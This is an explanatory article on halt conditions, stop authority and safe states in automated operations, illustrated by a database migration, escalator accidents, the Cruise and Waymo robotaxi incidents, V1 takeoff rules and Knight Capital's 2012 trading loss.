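# Halt conditions and stop authority in automated operational procedures

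## What halt conditions and stop authority are

A halt condition is a written statement of what a person or instrument must observe for a procedure to require a stop. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt an operation without first getting anyone else's consent. Drilling crews, airline pilots and chemical plant operators have long worked with both, and developers of AI systems have begun to write similar rules.

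A company is moving 400,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It does this at night with a script, a file of commands that a computer carries out in order. The script copies the records, counts them in both databases and then switches the company's website to the new one. At 4 a.m. a separate timed job deletes the old database. Tonight the script counts 400,000 records in the old database and 399,988 in the new one. It has no command for handling a mismatch, so it switches the website anyway. At 4 a.m. the timed job deletes the old database, which held the only copies of the 12 missing records.

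### The terms, on this example

The written list of steps is a procedure. It is automated because a machine carries out some or all of the steps, whether or not a person is watching. This procedure lacked a halt condition. A one-line instruction to stop if the two counts differ would have been enough.

Killing the script when the mismatch appears leaves the timed job running, and that job will still delete the old database. The procedure therefore also has to define a safe state, which is a condition that people can verify and can leave the operation in for a stated time without the hazard growing. Here that would be the website still running on the old database, with the deletion job cancelled. The company could leave things like that until Monday, and an engineer could check both facts in a minute.

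Suppose the engineer on duty holds stop authority. She can halt the copying on her own judgement, without calling her manager first. This matters most when a problem arises that no written halt condition covers. For example, the counts may match even though surnames have been copied into the postcode field, and the work then stops only if she has the authority to stop it. She need not also hold restart authority, which is the recognised power to declare that a halted operation may resume. The company might reserve that for the head of the data team, who would use it once somebody had accounted for the twelve records.

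The stop can go wrong in two ways. If the twelve records were test accounts that the script skips by design, the company has lost a night's work to a false halt, a stop made when no hazard was present. If the script instead drops twelve real customers and copies twelve others twice, the totals still agree and the work continues. This is a missed halt, a failure to stop when a hazard was present. A stricter check that compares every field of every record would catch this error, but it would also halt the work over a stray space at the end of an address.

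### Why people write them down beforehand

The person carrying out a procedure is often badly placed to decide whether it should continue. The engineer has an hour before the timed deletion. She can see that twelve records are missing, but not which ones or why. Her company has promised the new system for the morning, so she has a reason to find the mismatch harmless. The people who wrote the procedure a month earlier had more time and no deadline that night. They could decide in advance what a mismatch should mean, so that an engineer who stops the work can point to a rule instead of defending a hunch. A script isn't under that pressure, but it will still run to the end unless one of its commands provides for a stop.

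Even with a written halt condition, people may have to interpret partial information. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts a 2014 accident at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. High-pressure alarms sounded at 2:51 a.m., and the operators attributed them to condensate collecting in the vent pipes, a common and long-standing nuisance. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A halt condition that requires operators to judge the cause ("stop if the pressure reading indicates a leak") fails when they mistakenly settle on a harmless explanation. A condition based on the reading alone ("stop at this pressure, whatever the suspected cause") is harder to explain away, though it will produce more false halts.

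Automation makes a written halt condition more important, partly because automated systems work so fast. A clerk copying records by hand would notice after a few dozen that something was off and pause without being told to. A script can finish the whole job before anyone has looked at the first page of its output. Perez gives the example of an AI agent, a system that can act through tools such as a browser or an account as well as produce text, which sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Reversing the trades is slow, costly and only partly possible.

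Fewer people also watch, and those who do watch less well. Research on human oversight that Perez draws on finds that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, which is the normal situation of someone posted beside a machine in case it fails. The same research describes tendencies both to defer to the machine when it is wrong and to overrule it when it is right. Adding a person to an automated procedure is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. A check inside the script compares the counts the same way every night, but it won't catch the surnames in the postcode field if nobody thought to write that check. The argument for having both a written condition and a person with stop authority is that they are likely to miss different things.

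Halting a system, as Perez points out, doesn't cancel the tasks it has scheduled or recall the commands it has sent, so people have to deal with those one by one. The 4 a.m. deletion job is one such task. Whoever writes the halt condition has to know about that job, because the person who stops the system at 3 a.m. may be unaware of it.

### Who holds the brake: two older answers

Stop authority predates computers. In 1893 the U.S. Congress passed an act requiring that, from 1 January 1898, every train in interstate traffic have enough cars with power or train brakes for the engineer on the locomotive to control its speed "without requiring brakemen to use the common hand brake". The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* lists the Act as the source of the first substantive federal safety requirements for railroads. The Act gave one person the power to stop a train,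 which had depended on several people working separate brakes along it. Toyota's car plants are the familiar example of spreading such power among many people, where workers along the assembly line have a cord to pull when they see a problem.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University and wrote with AI agents in mind, argues that stopping is a practice that rules and institutions have to organise, not just a matter of fitting good brakes, cords or switches. He breaks this practice into four questions, which he later tests on some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm.

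Perez uses four terms to describe stopping a procedure. "Technical affordances" covers what can be stopped, where the stop acts, how quickly, and what damage the stop itself may do. "Interruption authority" covers who may stop it, the conditions on using that power, and whose objections the holder may override. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies a stop ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). "Epistemic standing" concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute a stop.

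How much evidence justifies a halt is easily confused with standing, which is whose report the company will act on. Suppose a customer telephones at 3 a.m. to say that her account has vanished. The company needs to know whether one vanished account is enough evidence to halt the copying, and also whether it will act on a customer's word or only on an engineer's finding. Even with a sensible threshold, a company can miss the hazard if nobody has to listen to the person who saw it first.

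Perez compares four kinds of machinery on these questions, and the answers change a good deal from one to the next.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The moving stairs, at once and in general safely | The process, but in stages, since an abrupt stop is itself dangerous | A train, with consequences for the others on the line | Parts of the system; a halt at one site may leave the rest running |
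| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators; regulators and courts | Passengers may raise the alarm; drivers and controllers may raise it and also judge the passengers' alarms | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part |
| What evidence justifies it? | A hazard in plain view | Readings beyond thresholds that standards and licences set beforehand | Signals that rule books define for each role | Largely the firm's own judgement |
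| Whose knowledge counts? | Everybody's | That of certified experts and regulatory officials | That of passengers and staff | Scattered among developer, deployer and user |

The physical answer limits all the others. As Perez concedes, no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, so a regulator who wants trains to stop soon enough has to lower the speed limit, lengthen the gap between trains or require better brakes. In the database example, the equivalent would be to delay the deletion by a week, so that even a slow human decision comes in time.

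Perez also discusses restarting, although it is not among the four questions. His model is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US aviation regulator grounded in March 2019 after two crashes. The regulator lifted the ban in November 2020 and issued a directive listing the corrective actions each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The test was proof of the repair, not the passage of time or the end of an accident investigation. Anyone writing a procedure should treat who may restart, and on what proof, as a fifth question, because a halt protects very little if anyone can reverse it a minute later.

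### The button at Davis station

By the table's criteria, stopping an escalator should go smoothly, because anyone can see the hazard, reach the red button, and press it without training or permission. After an accident in 2026, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway, said that any member of the public may stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the button marked "STOP" at its top or bottom.

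Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the foot of a descending escalator at Davis station in Somerville, just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez reports that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, and that nobody pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. He died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about a dozen people walked past before one of them called emergency services, some 18 minutes after the fall. Braddish's *Escalator accident* puts the number of people at more than a dozen.

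Indifference does not fully explain how the riders on the video behaved. Two of them saw that the man was in trouble and pulled at him briefly before moving on. The published accounts do not establish whether they failed to notice the button, did not connect it with what they saw, or doubted that it was up to them to press it. Perez also cites research on street cameras in several countries, which found that at least one bystander steps in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Public conflicts differ from escalator accidents, but the finding is a reason not to treat the bystanders' response in February as typical.

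Later events suggest the same. In June the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) notice reported that passers-by had pressed the emergency stop when loose clothing trapped someone on an escalator, and that rescuers freed the person unhurt. On 31 July the Davis escalator trapped a second rider, a woman whose clothing caught in the machinery as she reached the bottom. This time the person ahead of her hit the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, and she injured her hand.

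Between the two accidents at Davis, the MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. It may well have helped, but the February death had also been in the news for weeks, and in July somebody happened to be standing directly in front of the person who fell. A single success cannot show which of these made the difference. The formal position was the same in both months, since the button was there and anyone was allowed to press it.

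Permission to stop a process also differs from a duty to stop it. When everyone present may stop it, no particular person has the job of doing so, but a written procedure can assign that job to someone. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) reports that a rider with a pushcart fell backwards on an escalator at Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, and that the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later. This single incident is little evidence of how staff respond in general.

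Making the button more conspicuous risks more needless presses, which can throw riders off their feet because the emergency button stops the steps at once. For ordinary halts, an escalator can use a glide stop, which brings the steps to rest gently over about a metre and a half. Public alarms do attract misuse. Perez cites one British train operator that counted 219 malicious activations of its passenger alarms in 2018, with more than 4,100 minutes of delay. London leaves the equipment in plain sight and fines people who use it without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider.

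## Safe states: where a halt should leave the operation

A procedure has to specify both when to stop and what state the operation should be left in. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires that people can interrupt a high-risk AI system in a way that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". As Perez observes, the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state.

### Three tests

A state is safe to halt in if the operation can reach it from its current state, the state remains safe for long enough, and someone can verify that the operation has reached it.

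In the database example, the engineer can still reach her safe state at 3 a.m. by killing the script and cancelling the deletion, but by 4:05 the timed job has run and she no longer can. A safe state can become unreachable while people are still deciding whether to move to it. The steps taken to reach it must also do no harm, which is easy to forget when the state itself looks harmless.

How long a safe state must last depends on how soon help can come. The website can run on the old database until Monday only if the disk has room for a weekend of new orders. If the disk will fill on Sunday morning, the safe state lasts a day, and somebody has to come in on Saturday.

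Verification means checking the operation itself. Seeing that the job is gone from the schedule is stronger evidence that it was cancelled than having sent the cancel command.

Stopping does not always leave an operation in a safe state. For example, a car that halts on a level crossing could be hit by a train.

### Stops with the power off and stops with the power on

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what they do to the motors. The definitions below follow Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, and the effects on a robot arm come largely from the company's *Glossary*.

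| Category | Power to the motors | What a robot arm does | For emergencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on until the arm is still, then goes off | The arm slows down along its programmed path | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on during the stop and afterwards | The arm comes to rest under control, with its motors still live | No |

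The last column follows *Stop Category* by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, which reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the standard for emergency stops, likewise offers designers two categories, and they choose between them by assessing the risk. A motor that still has power can move again if its controls fail, so leaving it powered is unsafe while someone has a hand in the machine.

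A Category 0 stop can be unsafe because it cuts power that a machine may need to stop moving or hold a load. Some machines brake a heavy spinning part with the same motor that drives it. Without power the part coasts, and Schneider Electric, which makes control equipment, warns users to keep everyone out of the area until it has come to rest. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the power is cut.

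### Hold, stop and abort

The stop categories cover motion but not half-made products. Those are covered by ISA-88, a standard for batch control, which is the automation of processes that make a product in separate lots. ISA-88 distinguishes three commands that a machine operator might loosely call "stop".

Suppose a food factory is cooking a tank of soup when the thermometer starts giving odd readings. A hold brings the batch to a resting state from which it can continue. The stirrer keeps turning and the heater keeps the soup hot while someone fits a new thermometer, and then a restart command resumes the recipe. A stop ends the run in an orderly way, by cooling the soup and draining the tank. An abort ends it as quickly as possible but with less control over the result, so it might leave a full tank of hot soup with the valves shut. E Tech Group's *Understanding S88 States* lists "held"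 among the resting states and "stopped" and "aborted" among the final ones.

When a thermometer may be wrong, a hold is the least disruptive response, and people hesitate less over a halt that disrupts little. But a hold passes the second test only for as long as soup can sit in a hot tank. Whoever writes the procedure should therefore give every hold a time limit and say what happens when it runs out.

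ISA-88 systems also build in the third test. In the version that the software firm Sepasoft documents, the program running the recipe issues commands and the controller on the equipment reports states. After a hold command, the controller reports "holding" while the equipment is still reaching the held state and "held" only once it is there. The operator can therefore see whether the hold is complete, which is much more useful than knowing only that someone pressed the button.

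### Losing power, and shutting down in order

A power failure can happen at any time, and it can disable the instruments and pumps that people would use to respond. Designers of many plants therefore ensure that losing power is enough to put the plant in its safe state. A typical fuel valve has a spring that pushes it shut and compressed air that holds it open. If the air supply or the electrical signal fails, the spring closes the valve. Automatic air brakes on trains work the same way. Pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so a burst pipe puts them on.

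The designer still has to know which position is safe. A valve that feeds fuel to a burner should normally fail shut, and one that feeds cooling water to a hot vessel should normally fail open. This way of building plants also produces false halts, because a broken wire has the same effect as a real command to stop. Designers accept these false halts because otherwise a broken wire could disable a safety device without anyone noticing.

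Springs and valves aren't enough for a chemical plant when the hazard is already inside the vessel. In some reactors, two liquids combine and give off heat, which a stirrer and cooling water carry away. If an operator cuts all power, no more liquid enters, but the liquid already inside keeps reacting without stirring or cooling. Temperature and pressure rise, and the vessel may vent its contents, which is the release that, in Perez's account, the abrupt stop was supposed to prevent.

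In an orderly shutdown, the operators close the feed first and leave the stirrer and cooling running until the reaction has used up the reactants in the vessel. They lower the pressure and flush the vessel with an inert gas only after that. The stirrer and the cooling pump need backup power because the plant depends on them most after the decision to stop.

Operators who have to work out this order during an emergency may get it wrong. Control Global's *Next Steps*, a trade article from 2012, argued that this problem was worse in continuous plants than in batch plants. Batch processes start and stop frequently, so their engineers had to define the states in between. Most continuous plants had no such definitions, and when something went wrong their operators didn't automatically know how to reach a safe state. Emergency shutdown systems didn't fully solve this, because they generally weren't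 built to bring the plant down gracefully. ISA's *Automating procedures in the continuous process* describes one remedy, which is to program the plant as a chain of named states. The plant moves to the next state only when the measured conditions for that transition hold and, where the designer wants it, an operator has confirmed the move.

### Operations that cannot simply stop

An airliner cannot stop in the air, and its nearest safe state changes during the flight. Before take-off, the pilots calculate a decision speed, up to which they can still stop on the remaining runway. Once past it, they take off even if an engine has failed. In the air, they can circle in a holding pattern, which is safe for as long as the fuel allows. On the approach to landing, the substitute for stopping is a go-around, in which they climb away and try again. The hazard finally ends only on the ground, so the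 rules for twin-engine airliners keep a safe state within reach by limiting how many minutes' flying time they may be from a usable airport.

A software change seems easier to undo. Before the script changes anything, the company can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the system at that moment. If the work fails, the engineer restores that copy, which is called a rollback. Many databases automatically roll back failed transactions, which are small groups of changes that take effect either all together or not at all.

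The longer a rollback is delayed, the more new data it puts at risk. Suppose the website switches to the new database at 2:30 a.m. and the engineer discovers at nine that twelve records are missing. By then several hundred customers may have placed orders that exist only in the new database. Restoring the old one would recover the twelve records but lose the orders, unless someone first copied them back. At 2:35 the same rollback would have lost almost nothing. A procedure that relies on rollback should include a deadline for it. Someone should also restore the backup on a spare machine beforehand, since a backup that no one has ever restored fails the third test.

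Other steps cannot be reversed. The company can't unsend an email to 400,000 customers. It can refund a mistaken payment, but the refund is a second transaction that repairs only some of the damage, and the customer's rent payment may have bounced in the meantime. Stopping an AI agent leaves similar effects in place. Whoever writes a procedure can put such steps last, after every check that might reveal a mistake, or replace them with reversible ones, such as closing a customer's account without erasing the record. If neither is possible, the step can start small, with a thousand emails before the other 399,000.

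### Cruise: a safe place with a person in the way

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked too late, hit her and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it moved again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned and published with parts blacked out.

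The car was following its design. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either pulling over out of traffic or staying where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact fell and how severe it seemed. This time it misclassified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

Having the option to pull over makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. Cruise cars had previously become stranded and blocked streets, and Koopman conjectures that public criticism of those incidents influenced the design. After many minor collisions, the roadside would have been a better place to stop. In this case, the car had to drive over the woman beneath it to get there, so the roadside failed the first test, no matter how safe it was as a place to stop.

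Engineers say that an automated car in trouble should reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the standard defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Under that definition, a car parked at the roadside with someone underneath it could qualify.

The car also could not verify what it was doing. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them. The car stopped early because a wheel was slipping, which the system treated as a fault in its own movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

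Remote staff in Arizona had a video and sound connection within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. His follow-up article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. The staff might still have made the wrong decision, but they did see the pedestrian on the bonnet in the video, and the emergency crews who arrived eight minutes after the crash asked them to keep the car where it was.

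Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its units and said the update would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet that covers 100 million miles would have between one and ten on average. Designers can't list every such case in advance, but they can decide what the car does when it doesn't understand what it has hit, and the evidence favours having it stay still and ask for help.

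### Waymo: a safe state for one car

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stood still while waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could go. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request this confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

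A car that pauses at a junction for half a minute is in a reasonable safe state. It passes the second test only if remote staff answer its request soon, and every car was relying on the same staff. Suppose ten people each handle two requests a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, they can answer only 20, so the queue grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. The next car to join it will wait a quarter of an hour in the junction. These figures are invented, and Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, but the queue for any shared pool of staff will grow when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. A blackout makes that likely because all the cars face the same problem at once.

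According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, lights began to fail around noon, and the cars handled the outages for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and responses slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer.

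That last number has caused some confusion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo says it had there. Somebody seems to have read a count of stops as a count of cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops were ordinary waits in traffic, and that in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. It also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

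The cars still caused harm to people outside them. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo wouldn't tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders can't say how much of the evening's gridlock the cars caused.

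Suspending the service didn't clear the streets either. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, but the roads were already full. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces texts between Lurie, the city's mayor, and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie told her that a Waymo car was keeping a fire engine from a fire. At 8:24 she wrote that all the cars had pulled over or were heading back, and that given the congestion "pull over may be best at times". A commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first. It expresses doubt that a system which treats each car as independent can handle this well.

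Cruise's car moved when it should have waited for a person, while Waymo's cars waited for people who couldn't keep up. A design has to avoid both failures. A simple timer won't do that, because pulling over after thirty seconds without help is right at a dark junction but could be terrible after a collision. The safe state has to depend on why the car stopped. It also has to work for the whole fleet, so it needs to be tested with hundreds of cars halted at once and help slow to arrive.

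Waymo's changes solve only part of the problem. Waymo says a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so the cars there ask less often. The second change leaves more of the judgement to the car, which is defensible at a junction where thousands of crossings have gone well. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff.

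The problem came back in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Waymo cars held up traffic again during flooding in November. When more storms approached, the company suspended all service in the city from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Halting early cancels rides that might have gone well, but it lets the cars park while the streets are still clear.

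## When a procedure should require a stop

When Waymo suspended its service ahead of the November storms, it gave up fares to avoid gridlock that might never have happened. Every halt condition involves this kind of trade. People mostly set halt conditions by judgement, but simple arithmetic shows what they need to consider.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a warning appears partway through an operation. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, given the warning, and *L* the loss if the crew continues and the hazard is real. Halting causes a loss *C* whether or not the hazard is real. If it is real, the halt may come too late to prevent some of the damage, and *r* is the loss from that damage. In the database example, *C* is the missed deadline, *L* is the permanent loss of customer records, and *r* is the loss of any records the timed job had deleted before the engineer stopped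 it.

On average, continuing costs pL and halting costs C + pr. Halting therefore has the lower expected loss when C + pr is less than pL. As long as halting would prevent some of the loss, this is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*L* − *r*)

If a halt costs $1 million and would completely prevent a $10 billion loss, it is worth making when the chance of that loss is above 1 in 10,000, which is $1 million divided by $10 billion. A crew that is 99.9% sure the warning is false should still halt, because the remaining 0.1% chance is ten times that threshold.

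The threshold depends just as much on how much loss the halt can still prevent, so an early halt needs much less evidence than a late one. If the crew halts so late that $9.99 billion of the damage will happen anyway, the halt can save only $10 million, and the threshold rises to 1 in 10.

C has to include any harm that the halt itself may do, such as throwing escalator riders off their feet. A company that would go bankrupt from a $10 billion loss has reason to halt at even lower probabilities, since it can't average its losses over many tries. Nobody can estimate a probability to within 1 in 10,000 for a hazard they have never seen. The rule is most useful when the two losses are so far apart that no reasonable estimate of p would change the answer.

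### Why sound triggers lose respect

Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 operations, and a stop trigger catches 99% of hazards but also halts 1% of safe operations. In a million operations, the trigger will catch 99 of the 100 hazards and halt 9,999 of the 999,900 safe operations. Only 99 of the 10,098 halts, or about 1 in 102, will involve a hazard.

At the costs above, halting still saves far more than it costs. On average, 102 halts cost $102 million and prevent one loss of $10 billion.

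A crew that runs 100 operations a year will have about one halt a year and meet a real hazard about once a century. All its members may retire without having seen a necessary halt. They will conclude that the trigger is useless, because every halt they saw was unnecessary. Once they begin to override the trigger, it no longer protects anyone, even though it detects 99% of hazards.

The obvious remedy is a second check before each halt. Suppose this check is independent of the first, catches 99% of real hazards and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. The million operations now produce about 598 halts, of which 98, or nearly one in six, are for real hazards. However, the second check also dismisses one of the 99 real hazards that the first check caught. It saves about $9.5 billion in needless halts and costs about $9.9 billion in missed ones, so a company whose crews obeyed every alarm would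 be slightly better off without it. But real crews sometimes ignore alarms. Ignoring even one in a hundred would cost the company about $9.8 billion, so a second check that restored the crews' trust would easily be worth having.

### Many checks, and releases in stages

Adding checks also adds false halts. If a procedure has 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, about 64% of sound operations will halt at least once (1 − 0.95^20). Reducing that to 5% would require each check to give a false alarm only about once in 390 runs, and checks that lenient would normally miss more real faults.

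Software companies face this problem constantly because they change their systems so often. One answer is to keep the many checks but limit the disruption each halt causes. *Code Orange* (2025) describes how Cloudflare, which screens and delivers traffic for many websites, does this. A new version of its software first handles only employees' traffic, then that of a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. Before the release, the responsible team must define which measurements will count as success or failure, how the release will widen and what happens if it fails. If a stage fails, the system restores the old version automatically. Some teams set a low tolerance for errors even though this causes more false alarms.

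A false halt here delays one update. *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's follow-up article of May 2026, mentions a part of the network where the release process ran more than 50 times in a week, so a delayed update soon gets another chance. A real fault that gets through the first check has reached only a few customers by that point.

Stages work less well for rare faults. In the database example, 12 records out of 400,000 went missing. If the company had first moved a random 1% of its customers, the trial would have had about an 89% chance of including none of the twelve. In that case, it would have passed, correctly, but shown almost nothing about the missing records.

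### How long there is to decide

A halt also has to finish before the damage is done. Engineers call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an industry association that follows the international standard IEC 61508, measures it from the failure to the hazardous event, assuming that no safety system acts. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts the clock later, at the reading that sets off the automatic shutdown, because nobody may know when the original failure occurred. (A SIF, or safety instrumented function, is a shutdown of this kind.)

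The choice of starting point for the process safety time can make a plant look safer than it is. Suppose a cooling valve fails, the pressure reaches the shutdown limit 40 seconds later, and the vessel bursts 60 seconds after that. The process safety time is 100 seconds by EEMUA's definition and 60 by Dearden's. A common rule of thumb allows the shutdown to take up to half of it. EEMUA's definition therefore allows 50 seconds, but the shutdown doesn't begin until 40 seconds after the valve fails, so it could finish only 10 seconds before the burst. Dearden's definition allows 30 seconds, so the shutdown would finish at least 30 seconds before the burst.

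Dearden considers the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary. He argues that the spare time is needed because shutdown equipment slows with age as valves stick and sensors foul. A shutdown that takes 30 seconds when new and slows by 7% a year will take about 60 seconds after ten years, which uses up the whole margin. An electrical switch that barely ages needs far less spare time. Under his test, the sensor, controller and valve must still finish in time when they are at their slowest, just before replacement or overhaul. He admits that his default figures for ageing are rough, and recommends measuring how the equipment actually slows.

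Any human decision has to fit into the time between the alarm and the harm. If a vessel will burst a minute after the alarm, a procedure that requires the operator to telephone a supervisor first is useless, and the halt has to be automatic.

### V1: the last moment to begin stopping

On a runway, the limit is a speed called V1, or "decision speed", which pilots calculate before take-off. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its guide to take-off safety that the name "decision speed" is misleading, because V1 is the last point at which the pilot can begin to stop, so the decision has to come earlier. US regulations (eCFR) define V1 by the pilot's first action to stop, such as applying the brakes. According to an opinion column in AeroSafety World (2011), officials scrapped an older definition because it had caused "a great deal of misunderstanding and disagreement".

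Near V1, a heavy airliner covers 200 to 300 feet every second and is still accelerating, so a pilot who starts to decide at V1 and takes two seconds will need several hundred feet more runway. If the aircraft is as heavy as the runway allows, there won't be enough runway left to stop.

The FAA estimates that pilots reject about 1 take-off in 3,000. More than three-quarters of these stops happen at 80 knots or less, and those almost never end in an accident. The danger is in stopping at high speed. By the end of 2003, 97 rejected take-offs of Western-built jets had ended in runway overruns, which killed more than 400 people. In 55% of the overruns, the pilots began to stop after V1, the maximum speed at which they can start to stop and still stay on the runway. The FAA's review suggests that in about 52%, the aircraft could have taken off and landed again. One crew rejected the take-off because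 the copilot's side window had opened at four knots above V1. The aircraft hit a blast fence, which tore open its left wing, and caught fire.

These are the stops that went wrong, out of an estimated 143,000, and the reviewers judged them in hindsight. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can be certain what would have happened if the pilots had continued. But it also looked for the opposite mistake and found virtually no airline flight in which the pilots chose to continue and the aircraft then could not fly. Together, these findings are good evidence for the FAA's recommendation that pilots should not try to stop after V1 unless they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* shows why that exception matters, citing a 2017 accident involving an MD-83 airliner in which rejecting the take-off above V1 was the right decision.

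In the expected-loss rule, C rises with speed during takeoff and jumps at V1, the decision speed, because stopping beyond that speed may wreck the aircraft. A warning light that justifies stopping at 60 knots may not justify it at 150.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a halt condition

On 1 August 2012, a software error caused the American stockbroker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

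Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July its staff installed new code for this program a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Installing the code in stages gave no protection because nobody checked that it had reached every server. The eighth server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that switched it on. Knight had since moved the counter that used to stop this function when an order was complete, so the server kept sending small orders after that point. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades.

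Knight Capital lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. This average is only a rough guide, because the loss came from the shares Knight was left holding, and the SEC does not break it down by minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $307 million if people had taken 30 minutes to decide on a halt, while an automatic stop after one minute would have limited the loss to around $10 million.

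Stopping would have been expensive too, since the program handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Suppose, as a guess, that shutting it down for the morning would have cost $5 million. One minute in, about $450 million was still at stake, so the rule would have justified a halt if there was at least a 1 in 90 chance that the trades were an error.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the program. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. No control connected that limit to the program sending the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

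Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there as well and made things worse. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

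### A limit, a broken assumption or a doubt

Knight could have halted when a measured limit was exceeded, such as a $2 million position in that account. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average and would have passed the limit almost at once. A machine can enforce such a limit within a second, without anyone having to interpret it. But people have to choose the right quantity in advance and set the level well. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit set too low could have stopped trading on an ordinary morning.

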